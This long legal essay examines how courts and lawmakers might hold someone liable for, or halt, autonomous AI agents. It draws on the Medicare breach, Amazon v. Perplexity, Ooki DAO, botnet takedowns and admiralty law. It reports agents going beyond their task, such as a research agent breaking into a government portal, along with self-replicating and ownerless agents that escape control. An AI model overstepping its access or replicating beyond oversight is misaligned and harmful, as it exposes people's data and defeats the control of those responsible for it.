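Repeated incidents seem to be better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. The company is practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere, which resembles knowledge under the Model Penal Code, but criminal law usually concerns the particular act, and before any one test the company can be almost certain that nothing will happen. Similarly, a carmaker knows that people will die in its cars this year, but nobody charges it with knowingly killing them. The hacking statute requires intentional access, which is harder to prove than either recklessness or knowledge.

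### What the authorities did

American law enforcement has been cautious. The FBI had not announced any investigation when Tucker wrote on 24 September. Its director, Kash Patel, had told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude every company that had reported an incident, if the companies' accounts are right. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. In mid-October, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that California's attorney general had opened an inquiry but nobody had filed criminal charges.

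California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November is more promising than a prosecution, because much of civil law doesn't require intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair business practices. But the commission generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company also broke a specific rule or an earlier order.

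Australia responded with a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the company's slow disclosure, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

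A duty to report intrusions would be a good place to start, because a prosecutor enforcing it would have an ordinary human omission to prove. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. Although no human chose the intrusion, people at OpenAI knew about it for those four weeks and could have phoned the agency.

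In the United States, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to 葉, the bill would amend the hacking statute to make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Deployers would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call instead describes the test for deployers as reckless deployment, which would cover more cases.

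The half of the bill that covers developers would change the law considerably. Nearly any agent that is good at programming has some ability to hack, and its developer should know that, so most trials would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors could use documents and expert witnesses to prove that they weren't. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said executives could go to jail. American law rarely imprisons people for carelessness unless somebody dies, and a court that took *Morissette* seriously might read the provision narrowly. Fines for negligent companies, with prison reserved for reckless or dishonest executives, would be easier to defend.

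LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm proposed two civil changes at the same hearing. The first would let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent commits a cyberattack. The statute already lets some victims sue, but only over a violation, which requires intent, so a new right to sue would achieve little unless Congress also changed that requirement. The second would impose strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to such attacks. It would not have applied to the Medicare breach, which injured nobody.

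### Treating the agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay argue that courts can deal with autonomous software without deciding whether it has a mind. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal. Courts cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer intent from conduct, and they also impute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay call this a functional view of intent. It separates an agent's status, meaning whether it is a legal person, from attribution, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could treat what the agent did as intentional and then attribute it to a developer, deployer or user.

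They suggest five factors for deciding when to do so: how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it pursued its goal past obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. The Medicare agent scores highly on the first two. Its task was to research medical spending, and when it couldn't get one government body's data, it went after another's. The reliance factor hardly applies, since the agent wasn't trying to win anyone's trust.

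The comparison with human defendants is weaker than it looks. When a jury infers that a man carrying a crowbar at night meant to break in, it treats his conduct as evidence of what he was thinking. On the functional view, there is no further fact to infer from the conduct. Gervais and Nay can reply that contract law already binds people to the objective meaning of their words, whatever they privately meant. But contract law does this to protect the other party, who relied on those words. A criminal conviction is supposed to express blame, so it matters more whether anyone was to blame.

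Corporate intent doesn't fill the gap, because under *New York Central* a court attributes a human's intent to the company. If it attributed the software's intent instead, the company would be guilty however careful its staff had been. A legislature might accept that, but an American federal court probably couldn't, since only Congress can create federal crimes and judges are supposed to resolve serious ambiguities in the defendant's favour. A company would also struggle to predict how a judge would weigh five open-ended factors. Lee and colleagues present them mainly as a way to organise civil claims, where these objections are weaker.

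### Using the agent as evidence

*Operational Agency* still requires proof of human fault, and treats the agent's design and behaviour as evidence of it. The agent's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. An investigator then draws a graph of how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another, and uses it to divide responsibility.

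In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool, so each can say the copying was not their doing. The graph would connect the copying to the choices that made it possible, such as letting CreatorBot launch other agents without limits.

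In the Medicare case, the investigator would ask who approved an internal agent without the usual safeguards, who gave it internet access, and what they knew about earlier incidents. The answers could show that somebody consciously ignored a serious risk. They could also clear people, such as an employee who wrote the research question and had every reason to think the agent would obey the law.

The proposal seems sound for negligence and recklessness but doubtful for intent. If an agent breaks into a portal while pursuing a lawful research task, its persistence shows that it had a goal but is little evidence that its developer wanted a break-in. The more an agent departs from its instructions, the weaker its goals are as evidence of what any human intended. *Operational Agency* would therefore give prosecutors useful evidence under a law like the Hawley-Murphy bill, but would not help them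 prove the intentional access that the current statute requires.

The method also depends on records that the company holds. A developer that logged everything might give prosecutors the evidence to convict it, while one that kept few logs would leave gaps in the graph that create reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. Lawmakers would have to require companies to keep logs for the method to work fairly.

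Even complete logs of an ownerless agent's actions might lead only to a developer who has died or an account in a false name. A criminal court can't try a dead person or convict someone the police can't identify.

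## Can a court order an agent to stop?

A court can issue an injunction without finding anyone guilty. Even if a judge can't convict a company for what its software did, the judge can order the company to keep the software from doing it again. Suppose the agent that kept running after the catering company dissolved sends another five tonnes of ice to the yard beside the bookshop every Friday. The bookseller probably cares more about stopping the deliveries than about compensation.

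An order addressed to the agent would achieve little. The judge could email it to the agent, which might stop if its developer had trained it to follow the law. But the agent would then be stopping because of its training, since a court can't fine or jail software for ignoring an order. The judge needs a human or a company that can make the agent stop and has something to lose by refusing.

### Whom an injunction binds

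Under Rule 65(d) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, an injunction from an American federal court binds only the following people, if they have actual notice of it: the parties to the case, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them. "Agents" has its agency-law meaning here, so it doesn't cover software. The order must also describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail.

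A judge can punish disobedience as criminal contempt, which requires a wilful violation, or use civil contempt to fine or jail someone until they obey. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949) the Supreme Court held that civil contempt doesn't depend on intent, which makes it much easier to apply to AI than criminal law. If OpenAI were under an order to keep its agents out of Medicare's systems and one got in anyway, a court could hold the company in civil contempt even if every employee had wanted the agent to stay out.

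The company would have a defence if there was a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covered its conduct, or if it was unable to comply. Inability matters most for developers that publish their models openly, because they can stop offering downloads but can't delete the copies on other people's computers.

American courts are reluctant to bind people outside the case. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". Lawyers often add long lists of other people to an injunction, but the Fifth Circuit said in *Le Tourneau Co. of Georgia v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945) that naming people has no effect unless the law otherwise binds them. In *Harrington v. Colquitt County Board of Education* (1971), the same court rejected an order against every resident of a Georgia county because it was too broad.

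A year later, however, it upheld a contempt conviction in *United States v. Hall*. A judge overseeing the desegregation of a Florida high school had barred outsiders who knew of the order from its grounds. Hall, who was not a party, went in anyway, and argued that he had acted for his own purposes and not in concert with anybody. The court held that the order still bound him, because outsiders could otherwise undermine a judgment the judge had already given. It compared the order to a decree about a piece of property, which can bind anyone who comes into contact with that property. The bookseller could cite *Hall* to argue that an order about one identifiable agent binds anyone who knowingly hosts it. That seems to extend *Hall* too far, because the order there protected an existing judgment between real parties during an emergency at a school.

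An injunction may also not cover copies that the defendant distributed before the court issued it. LexPlug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc* summarises a 1998 case about *The Joy of Trek*, a book that Paramount said infringed its rights in *Star Trek*. The publisher had shipped nearly 6,000 copies to independent distributors and shops before the injunction. The court held that the injunction didn't stop those businesses from selling the copies they already owned. By the same reasoning, people who had downloaded an agent before an injunction against its developer could keep running it until somebody sued them too.

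### Amazon and the Comet shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a web browser called Comet in July 2025. Its optional assistant can shop on Amazon.com for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet identified itself to websites with the same label as Google's Chrome, so Amazon couldn't easily distinguish the assistant from a human customer.

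Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued four days later. It relied on a similar California law and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute that prosecutors also have difficulty using. A plaintiff suing under the federal statute must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon met this requirement by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

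On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies until trial) against Perplexity. She followed an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which users' permission did not entitle a company to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stay out. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), the order barred Perplexity, its employees and successors, and anyone acting in concert with it from using AI agents to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Perplexity also had to destroy the customer data it had obtained and file a declaration that it had complied. Chesney refused to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond that Perplexity wanted as security against its losses.

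The order covers the agents only as tools that Perplexity must not use. If Perplexity had disobeyed, Chesney could have fined the company, and anyone who signed a false declaration would have risked personal punishment. Perplexity could also have obeyed fairly easily, since the assistant can't act without instructions from Perplexity's servers.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. The hacking statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," the court wrote (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth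 Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The user, whose browser contacted Amazon directly, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers into criminals for using an AI browser.

The decision doesn't cover other claims, such as torts, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website from its developer's servers instead of the user's device.

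The ruling makes enforcement harder because it attributes access to users, who are the hardest people to enjoin. A retailer could sue customers who use Comet, but it would have to give notice to each one, and few retailers want to sue their customers. The ruling also treats software as only a tool and the user as the one who accesses a computer, so an agent with no user could enter a computer without anyone having accessed it in the statute's sense. A court would probably try to avoid that conclusion, and the Ninth Circuit left room to do so by limiting its holding to the facts of the case.

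The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request for reconsideration on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The contract claims are also difficult because it was Amazon's customers who agreed to its conditions when they opened their accounts, and Amazon may have to show that Perplexity agreed too or induced them to break the agreement. The trial is scheduled to start on 27 September 2027 (Miller, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, 2026).

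Amazon dealt with Muse, a new assistant from Meta, much faster. After Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon began blocking it in September and told users that an unauthorised agent had violated the site's conditions. Amazon didn't need a court order to do this, but blocking only works while a site can recognise the agent.

### Suing someone without a name

Amazon knew whom to sue, but an American plaintiff who doesn't can file against "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to demand records from companies that might identify him, such as an internet provider or an email service. In federal court the plaintiff normally has 90 days after filing to serve the defendant, though a judge can extend this. In a 1999 case about the domain name seescandy.com, a federal court in California required the plaintiff to show, among other things, that the missing defendant was a real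 person or entity that could be sued. Plaintiffs can usually show this easily, because a human registered the website or wrote the insulting post. If an agent has no owner, the records might lead only to the agent's own accounts.

English courts issue orders against "persons unknown". In 2003 the publisher of the Harry Potter books obtained one against whoever had offered stolen copies of the fifth novel to newspapers. The order described these people by what they had done, and the description was precise enough to tell who was covered.

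In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), the UK Supreme Court refused to let Bianca Cameron sue "the person unknown" who had hit her car and driven off. The court explained that a landowner can sue squatters without knowing their names because they can find the court papers on the door of the house they occupy. Nobody could deliver papers to the hit-and-run driver, who therefore could not learn of the case.

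An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet looks more like the squatters, because a claimant can describe the defendant as the person who controls that wallet and can send court papers to it. In June 2022 the High Court in London let Fabrizio D'Aloia, who said that a fake online brokerage had taken his cryptocurrency, serve unknown defendants by email and by sending a blockchain token containing the court papers to their wallets. The same month, a New York court allowed a similar method for LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had lost about $8 million to hackers. Both courts assumed that a human thief would look at the wallet. If only software controls the wallet, nobody learns of the case when the token arrives, as with Cameron's driver.

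D'Aloia sent his court papers successfully, but that didn't get his money back. In 2024 he lost his claim against Bitkub, an exchange that he said had received some of the coins, because he couldn't prove that those coins were his.

English law goes further than Rule 65(d) in one respect. In *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted that a court can enjoin "newcomers", people who have not yet done anything wrong and cannot be identified when the order is made. The applicant must show a compelling need, tell the court what absent people might say in their defence, and accept limits on the order's area and duration. An English judge could perhaps use this power against anyone who might in future host a particular dangerous agent. However, the council cases concerned camping on particular sites, and an agent can move to a server anywhere.

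American courts have accepted electronic service for over two decades. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved service by email on a Costa Rican gambling business that gave customers an email address but no street address where a process server could find it. Under the constitutional test the Supreme Court set in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the method must be reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to inform the people affected. The test doesn't require proof that they read the message.

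### A lawsuit in a chat box

In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, an organisation that had no office, officers or registered address. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run a piece of software.

Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that a company, bZeroX, first ran the software on the Ethereum blockchain, from 2019 to 2021. The software let customers make leveraged cryptocurrency trades, which are partly financed with borrowed money. In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, gave control to the DAO. Kistner told members that this would make the business "future-proof" against regulation. On 22 September 2022 bZeroX and the two founders agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty. The same day, the CFTC sued the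 DAO for running an illegal trading platform and acting as an unregistered broker.

The CFTC put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. On 3 October the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) approved the method and treated the DAO as served from 22 September.

Two venture capital firms and two cryptocurrency groups, none of them a party to the case, asked Judge William Orrick to reconsider. One of them, the DeFi Education Fund, argued that the CFTC had not shown that a chat box would give notice to the token holders who voted. At the hearing, the CFTC said it knew of token holders who lived and did business in the United States. Orrick had not known this, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022), and he ordered the CFTC to also serve two of them, Bean and Kistner.

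Orrick then upheld the service. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) reports that he treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, like a club that has never registered as a company. California law lets a judge order service on such an association through one or more of its members. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum Chat Box* (2022) explains that he also relied on a more general California statute about reasonable notice. Notice through the chat box was more likely to reach members than it might seem, since members had discussed the lawsuit on the forum.

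Nobody appeared for the DAO, and on 8 June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and that his court had power over it. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542 and a permanent injunction. It also permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and required it to shut down its website. According to the CFTC (2023), the shutdown order also covered any company that provided web hosting or domain registration for the site.

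It is unclear how much activity the order against Ooki DAO stopped. A host or registrar could take down the website, which was the easiest way for customers to reach the software. But the software ran on public blockchains, where no web host could delete it, and technically skilled customers could use it without the site. The CFTC called the result a "sweeping victory", while GRIP's *Questions linger as ‘precedent setting’ lawsuit orders Ooki DAO shut down* asked how anyone could get a DAO to pay. There seems to be no public record that the CFTC collected the penalty. It could most readily expect to collect the $250,000 from bZeroX and its founders, who could be identified and located.

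*Ooki DAO* helps a claimant against an online organisation with anonymous members, but much less against an ownerless agent. Orrick could send the papers to token holders because the DAO was an association of people, some of whom he could reach. Token holders who knew of the injunction and voted to keep the platform running would also have risked contempt. An agent that runs itself has no members, so leaving papers in its chat box might not notify anyone, even if the agent replied.

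### Orders to the companies in between

A court may be able to order the companies that supply an ownerless agent's server, domain name or payment service to stop.

In the United States, Rule 65(d) itself can bind a company that learns of an injunction and keeps helping the defendant, if that help counts as "active concert". Judges disagree about how much help is enough. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an injunction against people who posted defamatory statements on a website called Ripoff Report, but the posters ignored it. A federal appeals court in Chicago refused to make the website remove the statements, because doing nothing didn't amount to helping the posters. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), by contrast, a New York court held that an injunction against a music piracy site bound Cloudflare, a company that helped direct visitors to the site and kept doing so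 after it knew of the order. An agent's hosting company resembles Cloudflare more than Ripoff Report, because it supplies computing power for as long as the agent runs. If there is doubt about whether an injunction covers a host, the judge should clarify it, as a federal court noted in *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016).

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, gives federal courts another way to reach such a company. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court let a judge order a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, although the company had done nothing wrong. The burden on the company must be reasonable, and its help must support an existing case or order.

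Both powers have helped courts deal with botnets, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 John Does in Virginia over the Waledac botnet, which sent spam. The judge issued a sealed temporary order requiring VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to disable more than 270 domain names. This cut many of the infected computers off from the people controlling them. Nobody came to defend the domains, and the court later gave them to Microsoft by default judgment.

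The Justice Department went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. It sued 13 John Does in Connecticut under statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. The court let the government replace the criminals' servers with its own, which sent the program on infected American computers a command to stop running. Within ten days, signals from infected computers in the United States fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000. The government didn't remove the program from anyone's computer without the owner's written consent.

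The Coreflood case is probably the most useful precedent for an agent that no human controls. The court authorised the government to stop the software, so the order didn't depend on the software or its unknown makers obeying it. Warrants now serve a similar purpose in criminal investigations. Since December 2016, a federal judge has been able to issue a single warrant covering infected computers in many parts of the country. In 2021 the FBI used this power to remove malicious code from hundreds of private email servers before telling their owners.

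Someone still has to bring a case, and both botnet suits assumed that the John Does were human criminals. In the case of the caterer's agent, the bookseller might do better to sue the ice supplier. Once the supplier knows that the orders come from a dead company's software and that the deliveries keep flooding a basement, another delivery looks careless, and the judge can order the supplier to stop. English law makes it easier to get such an order against an innocent intermediary. In *Cartier v British Telecommunications* (2018), internet providers accepted that courts could order them to block websites selling counterfeit watches, even though the providers had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court ruled that the trademark owners should pay for the blocking.

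### Copies and foreign servers

An American judge can't enforce an order against a hosting company that has no staff, property or business in the United States. The domain registry's location may then matter more than the server's. VeriSign, the .com registry in Virginia, can disable any .com address even if the website is hosted in another country. This wouldn't stop an agent that has no website, or one that uses a domain from a foreign registry.

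In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google, which was not accused of any wrongdoing, to remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. The distributor, Datalink, had sold a competitor's technology as its own, ignored several injunctions, left British Columbia and kept selling from an unknown location. At Google's request, a federal court in California later ruled that the order was unenforceable in the United States. Datalink kept its websites, though it presumably lost customers because the order still applied elsewhere.

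Copies cause more trouble than borders if an agent can make new ones by itself. Suppose a takedown removes a fraction f of the copies, and the rest double in number every D days with nothing to slow them. The population is back to its old size after

t = D × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

days. If the copies double every five days, a takedown that removes 90% of them, about as good as the Coreflood result, gains about 17 days. Removing 99% gains 33 days. Zhou and Freeman's replication tests suggested that doubling in days is plausible, so courts would need orders that apply automatically to new copies, or a judge willing to issue another one every couple of weeks.

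In December 2021, for example, Google sued two Russians and 15 John Does in New York over Glupteba, a botnet that had infected about a million Windows computers, and obtained an order to disrupt it. Google later reported that the number of infected machines had dropped by 78%. But the botnet had a backup channel that hosting companies couldn't shut down, and security researchers found it active again in 2022. The two named defendants did appear in court, and the judge eventually punished them and their lawyer for trying to mislead the court.

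### People who never come to court

Speed and secrecy make these orders effective, because a criminal who hears about a takedown in advance can move, but they also mean that the judge hears only one side. Federal rules limit temporary orders without notice to 14 days unless the judge extends them, and the applicant must explain why it didn't warn the other side. A longer preliminary injunction requires notice. In a 1992 case, the Fifth Circuit held that a woman who was not a party to the lawsuit had not had proper notice of a motion to restrict her spending. She received the motion on a Thursday and asked for more time, but the trial court refused and granted it the following Monday.

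A takedown can harm innocent people even when the target deserves it. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained a Nevada court order giving it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose free service some criminals used. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its systems couldn't handle the load, and No-IP said that millions of its legitimate users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled. A similar order against a company that hosts AI agents could switch off thousands of harmless agents, including some that people rely on for their work.

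Orders to payment firms have attracted similar criticism. In a common type of trademark case, filed mostly in Chicago, a brand sues hundreds of foreign online sellers at once and gets a secret order that makes marketplaces and payment companies freeze the sellers' accounts. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in 2023 that many sellers settle because they can't reach their money, whether or not they did anything wrong.

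If an agent has no owner, the judge may hear from only one side. The Ooki case suggests a partial remedy. Outside groups objected and forced a hearing, which is the only reason Judge Orrick learned that the CFTC knew of token holders it could serve. A judge deciding whether to shut down an agent could appoint a lawyer to argue against the order, look for anyone who depends on the agent, and check whether it really has no owner.

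## How does admiralty law proceed against a ship instead of its owner?

Suppose a cargo ship leaving its berth in Norfolk, Virginia, swings too wide and crushes a dredger, causing $8 million of damage. The registered owner is a foreign company with no other assets, and nobody in Norfolk knows who controls it. By the next evening the ship could be far out in the Atlantic. Leibo and colleagues compare this old problem with that of ownerless agents. A lawsuit is probably futile against a shipowner who is foreign or who hides behind shell companies in a country that won't cooperate.

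But the ship is still in port, and it is worth $10 million. Admiralty law, which governs shipping, lets the dredging company sue the ship itself, in what is called an action in rem. The judge doesn't have to know who the owner is or have any power over them, as long as the ship is within the court's jurisdiction.

### From collision to auction

To sue the ship itself (an action in rem), the dredging company needs either a maritime lien, which is a claim attached to the ship, or a statute that separately allows the suit. The collision creates this lien immediately, without any agreement or registration. Unpaid crew wages and salvage (rescuing a ship in danger) also create liens, and in the United States so do most unpaid bills for fuel and repairs. The lien generally survives a sale, so the owner can't defeat it by selling the ship, and even an honest buyer may take the ship subject to a claim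 that no public register shows.

Supplemental Rule C of the federal rules requires a verified complaint, which means that someone swears it is true, according to OpenJurist's *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions*. The complaint must also describe the ship with reasonable particularity and state that the ship is in the court's district or will be there during the case. A lawyer can therefore prepare the papers while a ship is still at sea and wait for it to arrive.

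A judge reviews the complaint without telling the owner, who might otherwise order the ship to sail. If the conditions for an action in rem appear to exist, the judge orders the clerk to issue a warrant to arrest the ship. When there is no time to find a judge, the clerk can issue the warrant alone, but the claimant may later have to prove the urgency. The Supreme Court added the judge's review to the rules in 1985, after its due process decisions had cast doubt on seizures that no judge had approved.

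A US marshal or deputy then executes the warrant, according to the U.S. Marshals Service. The marshal typically goes aboard, gives the papers to the master (the captain) and posts a copy somewhere conspicuous, such as a window on the bridge. The ship may not leave after that. The claimant must advance the cost of guarding it, which can be thousands of dollars a day.

The arrest itself gives the owner notice, because a company that depends on freight payments soon finds out that its ship has stopped moving. If the ship isn't released within 14 days, the claimant must also publish a notice in a local newspaper, according to the rule's text as provided by the UK P&I Club, a mutual insurer for shipowners. Anyone who claims ownership of the ship or a right to possess it must file a sworn statement within 14 days of the arrest, unless the court allows more time, and then has 21 days to answer the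 complaint. The owner can also demand a prompt hearing, at which the claimant must justify the arrest. But an owner who wins there seldom gets compensation for the lost time, because American courts generally require proof that the claimant acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

Most owners get their ship released before trial by having their insurer promise in writing to pay any judgment. Once the claimant accepts, the ship can sail. Under *Local Admiralty Rule (c)* of the federal court that covers Norfolk, such an undertaking "shall become the party in place of the vessel". The dredging company's claim is then against the promise, which is usually safer than a claim against a ship that could sink. If the two sides can't agree on an amount, the judge sets it, up to the value of the ship or twice the claim, whichever is smaller.

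If nobody offers security, the court can order the marshal to auction the ship. It can do this even before judgment if the ship is deteriorating or costs too much to keep. The buyer gets a title that is good against everyone, including people who never heard of the case, and the old liens and mortgages become claims on the sale proceeds. Without this rule, bidders would offer much less, because they would have to allow for debts they didn't know about.

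Foreign registries have not always accepted such titles. The United Nations' Beijing Convention, which requires member countries to recognise clean titles from one another's court sales, entered into force on 17 February 2026, according to LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. The convention doesn't help a buyer whose ship is registered in a country that hasn't joined.

A sale is also very hard to undo. In 2009 the city of Riviera Beach, Florida, brought an action in rem against Fane Lozman's floating home over about $3,000 in unpaid dock fees. The city bought the home at the marshal's auction and destroyed it. In 2013 the Supreme Court decided that the home had not been a vessel, so the admiralty court had lacked jurisdiction. Lozman had contested the case at every stage, which an absent owner can't do.

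### Who gets the money

Suppose the Norfolk ship sells for $10 million. The court has spent $0.4 million on guarding and selling it, the crew are owed $0.6 million in wages, the dredging company claims $8 million, and a bank holds a $5 million mortgage. These add up to $14 million, so at least one claimant won't be paid in full.

The court pays custody costs first, because every other creditor benefits from keeping the ship afloat until the auction. After that, the federal statute on ship mortgages ranks a properly registered "preferred" mortgage ahead of other claims except "preferred maritime liens", which include liens for crew wages, salvage and damage from maritime torts such as a careless collision. The dredging company therefore ranks ahead of the bank, even if the mortgage is ten years older than the accident. Courts normally pay wages before collision claims, but the order doesn't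 matter here because the money covers both.

| Claim, in order of rank | Owed | Money left when its turn comes | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody and sale | $0.4 million | $10.0 million | $0.4 million | 0 |
| Crew wages | $0.6 million | $9.6 million | $0.6 million | 0 |
| Collision | $8.0 million | $9.0 million | $8.0 million | 0 |
| Mortgage | $5.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |

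The bank loses $4 million and the owner gets nothing. The bank did nothing wrong, but it chose to lend against this ship and could charge interest for the risk, whereas the dredging company never chose to deal with the ship. If the mortgage is foreign and an American supplier is owed $0.3 million for fuel delivered in Norfolk, the supplier generally ranks ahead of the bank too, which would leave the bank with $0.7 million.

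If the ship sold for only $6 million, the bank would get nothing and the dredging company would get $5 million of its $8 million. To get the other $3 million, the company would have to sue the owner in personam, but this owner has no other assets. In addition, a federal law of 1851 often lets shipowners limit their liability to what the ship is worth after the accident, plus its earnings from the voyage, if they neither knew of nor took part in the fault that caused the accident.

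### Ships that paid for other people's wrongs

Three nineteenth-century Supreme Court cases established that a ship could be liable even when its owner had done nothing wrong, or before anyone had proved a person guilty.

The US Navy captured the *Palmyra*, an armed brig with a Spanish privateering commission, and accused it of piracy. Its owner argued that the government had to convict a pirate before it could take the ship. In *The Palmyra* (1827), Justice Joseph Story rejected the argument, writing that the law considered the thing itself "primarily" as the offender. The government could therefore proceed against the brig whether or not it prosecuted the crew. The owner still got the brig back, because the justices could not agree that the evidence proved piracy.

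In 1840 Joseph Nunez, captain of the brig *Malek Adhel*, sailed from New York for Mexico and on the way stopped and fired on several other ships for no apparent reason. The owners had not ordered this and knew nothing about it, but in 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the brig, although not of its cargo. Justice Story defended the result on practical grounds, calling seizure of the ship "the only adequate means of suppressing the offence or wrong". He also pointed out that courts treated ships this way whatever the owner's character or conduct.

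In both of these cases the government wanted the ship for itself, as it does in modern civil forfeiture. *The China* (1868) extended the idea to a private claimant. The steamship *China* was leaving New York in 1863 when it collided with a brig, the *Kentucky*. The collision was the fault of a local pilot whom state law required the steamship to take. Respondeat superior was a poor basis for a claim, because the owners had not freely chosen the pilot and could hardly have refused one. The Court held the ship liable anyway, reasoning that this liability came from the commercial customs of the Middle Ages and didn't depend on the law of master and servant.

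In 1901, the Court held in *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Co. v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* that a shipowner was not personally liable for a compulsory pilot's mistake. A French steamship under such a pilot had damaged a pier in New York, and the pier's owner had sued the shipping company in personam. After the ruling, an American victim of a compulsory pilot's mistake could still have the ship seized, but could not recover from the owner's other property.

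English law had the opposite rule on compulsory pilots. In *The Halley*, also from 1868, the Privy Council refused to hold a British steamer liable for a collision in Belgian waters because a compulsory pilot had been in charge. Parliament removed this defence in the Pilotage Act 1913 by making owners liable for such pilots.

### Is the ship really the wrongdoer?

Lawyers have explained these rules in two ways. Under the personification theory, the ship is legally the wrongdoer, and its liability is separate from the owner's. Under the procedural theory, the real defendant is the owner, and arresting the ship is a way to make the owner come to court and provide security.

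In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes traced the personification of ships to an ancient desire for revenge on things that cause harm. English law had long made an object that killed someone, such as a cart, forfeit to the Crown, and people found it especially easy to think of a ship as alive. But Holmes thought the practice had lasted because it was useful. When the owner is abroad, the ship may be the only security available, and seizing it is much easier than making citizens sue in foreign courts.

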